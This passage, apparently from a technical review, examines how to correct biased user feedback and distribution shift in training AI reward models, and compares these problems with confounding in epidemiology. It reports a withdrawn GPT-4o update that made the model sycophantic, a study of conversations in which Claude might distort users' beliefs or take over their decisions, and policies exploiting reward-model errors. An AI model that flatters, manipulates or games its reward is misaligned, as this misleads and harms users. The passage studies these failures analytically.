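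The simulated feedback was also simpler than real feedback. According to the paper, the researchers hid likes at random, so every liked response had the same chance of getting a reaction, whatever the prompt or type of response. The data therefore seem to lack the variation in click rates that ImplicitRM is meant to handle and that can reverse a ranking. When the click rate is constant, counting missing reactions as dislikes makes every estimate too low but, with enough data, doesn't change the ranking. Underestimates lower R² even when the ranking is correct, so R² probably overstates ImplicitRM's advantage for ranking.

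In a more practical test, Wang and colleagues used several of the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, an AI judge rated 93% of the model's responses safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 90% for SelectMix and 84% for counting missing reactions as dislikes. It is uncertain whether this benefit would carry over to real user feedback, because even in the sparsest simulation 10% of liked responses got a reaction. Love reactions at Meta are so rare that the true share there is probably far lower.

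### Adding outside knowledge about click rates

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco propose supplying the missing information as assumptions. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and narrows it using the data. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, with wide margins around both figures. They make no strong assumption about satisfaction itself. The method sorts prompts into topics, estimates satisfaction in each, and averages the estimates, weighted by how common each topic is.

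They tested it on UltraFeedback, counting a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. By that standard, 62.5% of responses were satisfactory. They then simulated clicks, with a different click rate for each topic, and varied how much likelier dissatisfied users could be to click. The table gives the error in estimated satisfaction, in percentage points:

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates | Share of positive clicks | Weighting by each topic's overall click rate | Bayesian method |
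|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw share as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results show an error of only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked at the same rate. The correction increased the error in that case because it assumed a difference in click rates that did not exist, but it greatly reduced the error in the other three cases. At a click-rate ratio of 10, four Bayesian models without informative priors on click rates were off by 22 to 33 points, as expected when estimating three unknowns from two counts.

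However, the priors were unusually good. Satisfied users in the simulation clicked between 2% and 12% of the time, and 7% is the middle of that range. At a ratio of 10, about 4.4% of interactions received a thumbs-up. Without further modelling, dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 63%, which is almost exactly the correct answer.

A developer with a real product would have to get the priors from somewhere else. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest calculating them from the observed clicks by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. In the example with 10,000 users, 1.4% gave a thumbs-up, so the assumed click rate for satisfied users would be 2.8%. Dividing 1.4% by 2.8% just returns the assumed 50% satisfaction, while the true figure is 70%.

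They reply that this is not circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for any plausible level of satisfaction. The wide priors do make the method appropriately cautious, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations. But the intervals were typically 40 points wide, too wide for a developer to tell whether a new model version had improved satisfaction by five points. Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking the result against a small set of interactions with known human judgements, which would provide the missing information much more reliably.

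### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) makes a more limited claim about the role of thumbs-up data than commentators, who often blame it for this behavior.

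The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that each change may have played a part and that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

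Neither statement says that users who click differ from users who don't. Flattery may please most users in the moment, and if so, it would have been rewarded even if every user had given a rating. In OpenAI's small randomised test before the release, users who tried the update seemed to like it, which is consistent with this explanation. But the test also relied partly on thumbs-up data, so it can't rule out selective feedback. The case is good evidence that rewarding clicks can be risky, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause.

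*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's data to study conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, these received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

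Sharma and colleagues warn that the new models may not explain the apparent increase in such conversations, because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, as may users' trust in AI. They also examined a large random sample of conversations, which does not depend on who chooses to give feedback, but it covered only one week in December 2025. Similar samples from before and after the May releases would show whether the increase was real.

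## Can reweighting by the old model's probabilities repair a reward model?

Developers can know exactly how likely a model was to write a response, though they rarely know how likely a user was to click a button. A language model computes a probability for each possible token (a word or part of a word) before picking one, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the propensity of the whole response. With these numbers, a developer can use importance weighting, which weights each logged example by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. This corrects for distribution shift in principle without any new ratings, but the weights are usually too extreme to use on responses of ordinary length, and even perfect weights do not remove hidden confounding.

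### Estimating a new model's approval from an old log

Let μ be the logging policy, π the target policy, and J(y) the average judgement people would give to response y. The target policy's average judgement on a prompt x is

Σ π(y|x) × J(y) = Σ μ(y|x) × w(y) × J(y), where w(y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Both sums run over all possible responses, and they are equal because μ(y|x) cancels on the right. The left side averages over the new model's responses, which nobody has rated, while the right side averages over the old model's responses, which people have rated, with each judgement multiplied by the importance weight w. The cancellation fails if μ(y|x) is zero for a response that the new model can write, so the method requires overlap.

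Suppose the old model includes a worked example in 10% of its responses and the new model in 50%. Users approve of 80% of responses with a worked example and 60% of those without. In a log of 1,000 old responses, users approve of 80 of the 100 with an example and 540 of the other 900, or 62% overall. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for responses with an example and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the rest. The weighted average is (5 × 80 + 0.56 × 540) / 1,000 = 70%, which is the approval rate the new model would get.

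This task is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. In the standard estimators below, r̂ is a reward model's prediction of the judgement and n is the number of logged responses.

| Estimator | Calculation | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Average of r̂ over the target policy's responses | The reward model |
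| Inverse-propensity | Sum of w × J, divided by n | The probabilities |
| Self-normalised | Sum of w × J, divided by the sum of w | The probabilities |
| Doubly robust | Direct estimate plus the average of w × (J − r̂) | Either the reward model or the probabilities |

The self-normalised estimator corrects for chance variation in the total weight by dividing by that total. If the log happened to contain 120 worked examples instead of 100, with the same approval rates, the weights would add up to 1,089. Inverse-propensity weighting would then give 77%, while the self-normalised estimator would give 71%. The correction introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

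The doubly robust estimator uses the weighted log to correct the reward model's predictions. Suppose the reward model ignores worked examples and predicts 62% for every response. Logged responses with an example did 18 points better than predicted, and the others did 2 points worse. After weighting, these errors add 9 points and subtract 1, which brings the estimate to the correct 70%. If the reward model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero for each kind of response, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

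If the developer has recorded the right probabilities, the estimator's main benefit is a limited reduction in variance. Suppose every kind of response has a 70% approval rate. Even a perfect reward model would then reduce the variance due to extreme weights only about threefold, because it cannot predict which individual users will approve.

### A test on logged rankings

These methods are much older than language models. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1952 paper on sampling for inverse-propensity weighting and a 1994 paper on missing data for the doubly robust approach, and adapts both methods to rankings. In its setting, a policy gives a person a ranked list of responses and the person reorders it. The policy's value is the probability that its first choice is also the person's. The paper estimates this value for a new policy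 from lists that the old policy produced.

Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting compares the probabilities of whole ordered lists. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's ranking depends only on which responses are on the list, so they weight by the set of responses instead. Seven responses can form 5,040 ordered lists but only one set, so if a person ranks all seven, every weight is 1 and weighting adds no variance to the estimate. The assumption would fail if people tended to favour whichever response came first.

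The team tested the estimators on 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. Phi3 was the logging policy, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. Set-based inverse-propensity weighting was the most accurate method for lists of more than two responses, while ordinary inverse-propensity weighting was the least accurate at every list length. With two responses, the direct method did well because most contests were close to even, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right and weighting only added noise.

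This was an easier problem than evaluating a real chatbot, which chooses among a vast number of possible texts. The researchers computed each model's probabilities for the seven available responses and rescaled them to add up to 1, as if the model could write nothing else. The weights stay moderate because there are so few options.

### How the weights grow with length

The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model gives every token of a 200-token response a 5% higher probability than the old model did, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A comparison contains two responses, so if both have this weight, the comparison's weight is about 300 million. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons where the other weights are near 1, this one would far outweigh all the others combined.

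Small differences do less harm when they go in both directions. The effective size of a weighted sample is roughly its actual size divided by the average squared weight. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, independently of the others, 100,000 responses of 200 tokens have an effective size of about 61,000. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, the effective size falls to about 39, and for 100,000 comparisons between two such responses it is less than one.

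The average squared weight is also at least e^D, where D is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, quality collapsed in the first round at a divergence of about 200, and e^200 has 87 digits. No log of old responses could be large enough for exact weighting at that divergence. Weighting is therefore least practical when the policy has moved far from its old responses, which is when a reward model most needs correcting.

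Most recent work on importance weights for language models concerns a milder problem, updating a policy on responses from a slightly older copy of itself. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, includes "stale checkpoints" among the sources of data that its weights can correct for. Researchers have several ways to keep the weights under control, each with a cost:

- **Weighting each token by its own ratio.** *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that this corrects the choice of each token but not the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. The error grows with the total drift over the response.
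- **Multiplying the ratios up to the current token.** *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes this as a way to correct the preceding text without adding variance from later tokens. The product can still become extreme late in a long response.
- **Taking the geometric mean of the ratios.** If every ratio is 1.05, this gives 1.05 for both a 20-token and a 200-token response, although the exact weights are 2.7 and 17,000.
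- **Shrinking extreme weights smoothly.** Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, replace w with w^a × exp(b(1 − w)), where a and b are constants. This keeps weights near 1 almost unchanged but reduces a weight of 17,000 to practically zero, so training ignores some of the responses that the new model favours most.

Shen and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. When they split each large batch of responses into eight updates, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with their method averaged 70.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 59.1% when trained with the best alternative. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods only tied, at 60.9%. Training remained stable even with 64 updates per batch.

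These results show that adjusted weights can make slightly old responses usable. But the oldest responses were only 63 updates behind the policy, whereas a feedback dataset may be months old. The rewards also came from checking answers, so there was no reward model to go out of date.

### Retraining the reward model with weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies importance weighting to the reward model itself, in a method called OCRM. The argument for it again concerns misspecified reward models. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit comparisons of the old model's responses, and θ* those that best fit comparisons of the new model's. If L is the average Bradley–Terry penalty on the new model's responses, then by definition

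L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

Ordinary training approaches θ° rather than θ*, even with unlimited data, so statisticians call it an inconsistent estimator of θ*. If the reward model could match human judgement exactly, the same parameters would be best for both models, and weighting would be unnecessary with enough data.

OCRM multiplies each comparison's penalty by a weight:

w × [−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))], where w = π(chosen|x) π(rejected|x) / (μ(chosen|x) μ(rejected|x))

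In the earlier example with three styles of response, the log contains mostly chatty responses. Reweighting it to match a model that writes mostly brief ones would, given enough comparisons, raise the predicted share of raters who choose brief over step-by-step from 24% to 64%, close to the true 67%.

The full ratio would also include the probability of the prompt and the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. Both cancel because the derivation assumes they are the same in the old data and the new setting. Confounding breaks this assumption. If the new model came with harder prompts or different raters, the weights would correct the mix of responses but not the differences in prompts or raters.

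The paper also proves a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters θ̃ that best fit the weighted comparisons satisfy

L(θ̃) − L(θ*) ≤ 4WR + WC √((2/N) ln(2/δ))

N is the number of comparisons, W the largest possible weight, C the largest possible penalty, and R a measure of how easily the reward model can fit random noise. R shrinks as N grows, so with enough data the weighted reward model does as well as θ*. But the bound is loose when W is large. For the 278,496 comparisons in the summarisation experiments and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.5% of C if W is 1, but about 1.5 million times C if W is 300 million. The error cannot exceed C anyway, so the bound is uninformative in the second case.

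Ideally, the developer would retrain the reward model after every policy update. Since this would take too much computation, OCRM works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the original model's responses.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, so that the penalty now discourages drifting from it rather than from the original model. Then reset the optimiser and the value function, which predicts rewards during training, and return to step 2.

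A gold reward model supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
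| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM did better in every row, though only the first row averages over several seeds (three). OCRM also did better when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, with the win rate for summaries rising from 57.0% to 70.4% after three stages. The procedure as a whole seems to work, at least with simulated raters.

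### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Exact weights would have had very high variance, so the language model experiments used a flattened version:

w = (P_new / (0.9 × P_old + 0.1 × P_new))^0.001

P_new and P_old are the probabilities of the pair of responses under the current and original policies. The fraction cannot exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Even without the mixture in the denominator, the pair with an exact weight of 300 million would have a flattened weight of only 1.02.

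Weights can fall further below 1, but only slowly. If every token in two 106-token responses became 40% less likely, the pair would still have a weight of 0.90. The paper does not report the distribution of the weights, but these limits suggest that the retrained reward models were trained on nearly the same loss as the first one. An appendix describes the exponent of 0.001 as approximately giving the geometric mean of the token ratios for 106-token responses, but the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 1/106, roughly nine times as large.

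The researchers also tested parts of the method separately, using one seed of Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| Changing the KL reference, with the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the full two-stage method and 12.1 for three stages. That leaves about 1 point with two stages, or 4 with three, for everything else, including the weights. In the main experiment, win rates had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points between seeds, so a 1-point difference on one seed is no real evidence of a benefit, and a 4-point difference is only weak evidence.

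Even a real 4-point gain might not come from the reweighting. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons can make different random errors, so the policy could no longer exploit the first one's errors. To test this, the researchers could have retrained the reward model with every comparison's weight set to 1, but they report no such run.

If the weights caused the gain, changing their strength should also change the win rate. Without the mixture in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave two-stage win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Over that range, the weight of the pair with a raw weight of 300 million rises from 1.02 to 1.8, but the win rate shows no clear trend.

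*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead researcher, provides more evidence that the KL reference matters. For Pythia 1B, on the same summarisation task with the same gold model, repeatedly changing the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% without a reweighted reward model. This is higher than OCRM's 73.6%, although the later experiments used tuned penalties, a different training algorithm and more gradient steps. The change did not help Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

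Changing the reference works partly by weakening the penalty. With the same reward model, two stages have the same ideal policy as a single stage with half the penalty. But in both papers, weakening the penalty alone worked less well than changing the reference. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training in each stage moves the policy to regions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward. In one run, the reward model became more accurate as the policy moved to such regions. If so, the method keeps the policy where the reward model is already accurate and leaves the reward model unchanged.

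The best evidence that the weights themselves help comes from OCRM's toy experiment, which used points on a plane as responses and did not flatten the weights. The retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled. Importance weighting can correct a misspecified reward model when responses are this simple. In the language model experiments, though, the weights probably explain little of the gain, and possibly none.

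### Methods that do not use logged probabilities

Another approach is to train a reward model to treat old and new responses alike. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method for this, DIAL, which needs rated responses from one source and unrated responses from another. A developer could use rated responses from the old model and unrated responses from the new one, which are easy to generate.

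DIAL works much like the adversarial balancing of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, but it hides the source of a response instead of the rater's objective. The part of the network that tries to identify the source, called the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a ratio of probabilities, this distance remains meaningful when the two sources have no responses in common. Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

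error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance

where K limits how quickly the reward can change as the response changes.

DIAL improved average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when moving from polished to messy internet text. The results were weaker when moving from short arguments to long student essays, where the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56. A simpler baseline did equally well, and a reward model trained on essay ratings reached 0.86.

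None of these tests involved successive versions of one model, where hiding the source could be harmful. If the new model is better because its responses include worked examples, a representation that makes old and new responses indistinguishable may discard that information, leaving the reward model unable to reward the improvement. The bound also assumes that the same standard of quality applies to both sources, so it does not cover a change of raters.

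Distributionally robust training prepares for an unknown shift by minimising the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training data. The usual version gives exponentially more weight to examples with a high loss. Some of those examples are mislabelled, so the method can become too pessimistic. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by also giving more weight to examples that resemble a trusted target distribution.

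They estimate the resemblance with a classifier trained on equal numbers of responses from both distributions. If c is the classifier's probability that a response comes from the target distribution, the ratio of the two distributions is c / (1 − c), so a response with c = 0.9 is nine times as common in the target distribution as in the other. A developer who has lost the old model's probabilities could train such a classifier on old and new responses. But if the classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly, c is near 0 or 1 and the ratios become extreme again.

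Zhu and colleagues tested their method on policy training rather than reward models. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it raised the win rate of direct preference optimisation from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral-7B. An existing method for noisy labels did better on Mistral, at 77.8%. Their classifier learned from the preference labels, treating chosen responses as the target and rejected ones as the alternative, so any confounding in those labels will carry over to the weights.

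### Lost probabilities, missing responses and hidden causes

A feedback log may not contain what a developer needs to calculate exact weights, which is either the old model's recorded probabilities or the model itself, along with any hidden instructions, remembered context and sampling settings. OCRM requires these probabilities for every comparison, so it cannot use preference data from unknown models. Even a saved model may not reproduce the original probabilities exactly, because generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text.

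The propensity can also differ from the model's probability. In part of Anthropic's 2022 data, a reward model usually picked the best of 16 drafts. If the model writes response y with probability μ(y), and a share F of its drafts score lower, the probability of y being picked is about 16 × μ(y) × F^15. For a draft with a median score, this is about 2,000 times lower than μ(y). Weights based only on μ(y) would be wrong by the same factor.

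If the old model never writes worked examples and the new one does so half the time, every logged response has a weight of 0.5. With the approval rates from the first example, inverse-propensity weighting then gives 30% and self-normalised weighting gives 60%, but the true rate is 70%. The doubly robust estimate is right only if the reward model is right about responses that nobody has rated. The lack of overlap is detectable here because the average weight is 0.5, when it should be close to 1. But with long responses, the average is often far below 1 even when there is overlap, because most of the total weight belongs to responses too rare to appear in the log.

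Hidden confounding can give a precise but wrong answer even when the weights are moderate and every response has a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose half of users like concise answers, and 80% of those users choose a concise model, compared with 20% of the other half. The first group approves of 90% of concise answers and the second group 50%, so a model that gave everyone concise answers would get 70% approval.

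In the log, half the answers are concise, and users approve of 82% of the concise ones, because most of the users who see them like concision. For a target policy that always answers concisely, the weight is 1/0.5 = 2 for concise answers and 0 for the rest. The estimate is 2 × 0.5 × 82% = 82%, which is 12 points too high. The doubly robust estimator gives the same estimate, because a reward model trained on this log also predicts 82%.

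If the log recorded each user's taste, the developer could use propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5. Concise answers would then have weights of 1.25 for users who like them and 5 for those who don't, and the estimate would be the correct 70%. The old model's probabilities cannot provide these propensities, because they measure how likely the model was to produce an answer, not how likely a user was to choose that model. They also don't show which users chose to leave a rating. Without a record of taste, the developer could only estimate a range for the error by assuming how strongly taste affects both the choice of model and the rating.

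## How do epidemiologists handle treatments given for a reason?

Epidemiologists, who study disease and its treatment in large groups of people, often have to rely on records of ordinary care. In ordinary care, doctors choose treatments for a reason, as chatbot users do when they pick their own model. People who get a drug are often sicker to begin with than people who don't, so a useful drug can look harmful. Epidemiologists call this bias confounding by indication, because an indication is a medical reason for a treatment.

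Digoxin, a drug for heart failure and irregular heartbeats, is a good example. *Digoxin Revisited* describes the 1997 DIG trial, which randomly assigned 6,800 people with heart failure to digoxin or a placebo. Over about three years, 34.8% of the digoxin group and 35.1% of the placebo group died, so the drug had little or no effect on survival. But fewer people in the digoxin group went to hospital with worsening heart failure (26.8%, compared with 34.7% of the placebo group).

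Digoxin looks deadly in records of ordinary care. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, found that British heart failure patients who started digoxin died at about twice the rate of those who didn't. But the two groups already differed before treatment. Of the patients who started digoxin, 87% had atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, compared with 34% of the others. The digoxin group was also more likely to have kidney disease and to need drugs that remove excess fluid.

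An invented drug that prevents a fifth of deaths shows how this happens:

| | Patients | Share who get the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Severe illness | 1,000 | 70% | 32% | 40% |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. Overall, though, 29% of treated patients die, compared with 17.5% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to raise the risk by two thirds.

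### Matching and weighting

If the records include severity, a researcher can weight the patients by their propensities, just as the commuter could weight her trips. A treated patient with mild illness then counts 10 times, and a treated patient with severe illness counts 1.4 times. The weighted death rates are 20% with the drug and 25% without it, which correctly shows that the drug reduces deaths by a fifth.

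Matching pairs each treated patient with an untreated one who was about equally likely to get the drug. Of the patients with severe illness, 700 were treated and only 300 were not, so 400 treated patients cannot be matched. Among the 400 matched pairs, 26% of treated and 32.5% of untreated patients die. The reduction is again a fifth, but the result describes a different mix of patients.

Both methods depend on an accurate record of severity. If the record were wrong for one patient in five, the drug would still look 38% deadlier than no treatment after weighting. Something like this may have happened with digoxin. *Effect of Digoxin Therapy on Mortality in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* pools studies that adjusted for recorded differences, 11 of them by propensity matching, and still finds a 17% higher death rate among people taking the drug. *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation*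 attributes such findings to confounding rather than toxicity. That explanation is plausible, but the DIG trial can't test it in patients with atrial fibrillation because everyone in the trial had a regular heart rhythm.

### Fairer comparisons and checks for hidden bias

Researchers can also reduce confounding by using an active comparator, which means comparing treated patients with patients who start a different drug for the same condition. The two groups have usually reached a similar point in their illness, so they resemble each other more than treated and untreated people do. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies*, give the example of a study that compared two COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. People who choose different vaccines probably differ less from each other than vaccinated people differ from unvaccinated people. However,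 an active comparator only shows which treatment is better, not whether either is better than no treatment.

Epidemiologists also often restrict a study to new users, people who start the drug during the study after a period without it. Long-term users are a selected group, because people whom the drug harmed early may have stopped taking it or died.

Epidemiologists check for remaining confounding with controls, which are comparisons with a known answer. In a negative control, the treatment should have no effect. Hormone therapy, for example, should not affect the risk of pneumonia, so a difference in pneumonia between users and non-users would suggest that the groups differ in some other way. In a positive control, the treatment has a known effect, which the analysis should reproduce. Researchers can also study both starting and stopping a drug. If both appear to protect people, at least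 one of the comparisons is unfair.

Controls are useful warnings, but passing them doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Wang and Schneeweiss's *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023) used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials and checked 35 control outcomes, 83% of which came out as expected. The worst mismatch was with IMPACT, a lung disease trial. The treatment reduced the main outcome by 15% in the trial, but the records suggested a 13% increase, even though the control outcome, pneumonia, came out as expected. Most of the imitations that failed a control still agreed well with their trials.

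### Writing the protocol of a trial that nobody ran

Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, combined many of these ideas in one procedure, target trial emulation. The researcher first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it as closely as the records allow. Their example is the effect of hormone therapy after menopause on breast cancer:

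| Element | Target trial | Emulation with insurance records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | The same criteria, using only information from before follow-up starts |
| Treatment strategies | Start oestrogen plus progestin and continue unless certain illnesses occur, or take no hormone therapy | The same strategies, as women follow them in ordinary care |
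| Assignment | Random, with participants aware of their group | According to whether a woman starts therapy, with adjustment for confounders |
| Follow-up | From randomisation until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | From the moment a woman is eligible and does or doesn't start therapy |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by a cancer specialist | A diagnosis code, which researchers should check against medical records |
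| Causal contrast | The effect of being assigned to a strategy, and the effect of following it | The effect of starting therapy, and the effect of following the strategy |
| Analysis plan | Compare five-year risks, adjusting for reasons why people leave the study or abandon their strategy | The same, plus adjustment for differences at the start |

The protocol can show that the records cannot answer the original question. If the trial would exclude women with calcium deposits in the breast, but the insurer recorded only that a scan took place, not its result, the researcher has to emulate a different trial. Even when every other element matches, the emulation will differ in how treatment was assigned, which *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* calls the only unavoidable difference between a target trial and its emulation.

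### Why everything has to start at time zero

In a randomised trial, a patient qualifies, joins a treatment group and enters follow-up at about the same moment, which epidemiologists call time zero. Medical records have no built-in time zero, and a researcher who chooses different dates for the three events can create bias even without confounding.

Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, explain this with aspirin after surgery for colon cancer. Suppose 500 patients start aspirin, 500 don't, and aspirin has no effect. In each group, 50 people die in the first year and 50 in the second. A researcher decides to count only people who filled at least three prescriptions as aspirin users, which takes a year. The 50 who started aspirin but died in the first year then count as non-users:

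| | Patients | Deaths within two years | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Users" | 450 | 50 | 11% |
| "Non-users" | 550 | 150 | 27% |

A useless drug now appears to prevent more than half of deaths. The first year is called immortal time, because nobody could die during it and still count as a user. Epidemiologists avoid this error by grouping patients by what they did at time zero and keeping them in those groups. Each group then has 100 deaths among 500 patients, as expected for a useless drug.

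The effect can be just as large in real data. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in two groups, was 0.56, suggesting a 44% lower rate. With an aligned design it was 1.12, compatible with the result of a randomised trial. The paper also cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates.

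Sometimes a patient's group isn't clear at time zero. If a trial would allow three months to start a drug, a patient who dies in the second month without starting it could belong to either group. Researchers can enter a copy of the patient in each group, so that the death counts in both. If the patient survives and starts the drug, they stop following the copy in the "no drug" group and use weights to correct for its removal.

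### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Several studies in the 1980s and 1990s reported that hormone therapy reduced heart disease in women after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) recounts how a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, refuted this in 2002. Women assigned to start the therapy had more heart disease than those assigned to a placebo.

One explanation is that the earlier studies compared current users with non-users. As an exaggerated example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 women are prone to heart attacks, and each year a tenth of the prone women who haven't yet had one have their first. Suppose also that hormone therapy triggers an attack in half of the prone women within a year and then has no further effect.

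| Heart attacks per 1,000 women at the start | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Women who start therapy | 50 | 5 |
| Women who don't | 10 | 9 |

A study that recruits healthy women at the end of the first year captures only the data in the second column, and the therapy appears to protect them. By then, many of the women it would harm have already had heart attacks and are no longer eligible. A study that follows women from the day they start the therapy includes all 55 attacks among users, compared with 19 among non-users.

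Hernán and a different group of colleagues tested this explanation in 2008 by reanalysing the data from one of the earlier studies. They compared women who had just started therapy with women who hadn't, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's. Since the data were the same, the design of the original analysis probably accounts for much of the discrepancy. The test wasn't blind, though, because the researchers already knew the trial's result.

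*Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* proposes another explanation, that users and non-users differed in unrecorded ways. Whether women took hormones depended partly on their ideas about youth and femininity, which may be linked to other influences on health. In one study, adjusting for socioeconomic status brought the results close to those of randomised trials. Both explanations could be partly right, but a better protocol can fix only the first problem.

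### How often emulations match real trials

Wang and Schneeweiss carried out the best-known test of emulation in a project called RCT-DUPLICATE. They chose trials that insurance records seemed able to imitate, registered each analysis plan in advance, and used propensity matching to balance more than 100 patient characteristics. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later reviewed a broader set of emulations from 49 studies. The table compares the two:

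| Set of emulations | Number | Correlation with trial results | Estimate within the trial's 95% interval | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, looser imitations | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| 2026 review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

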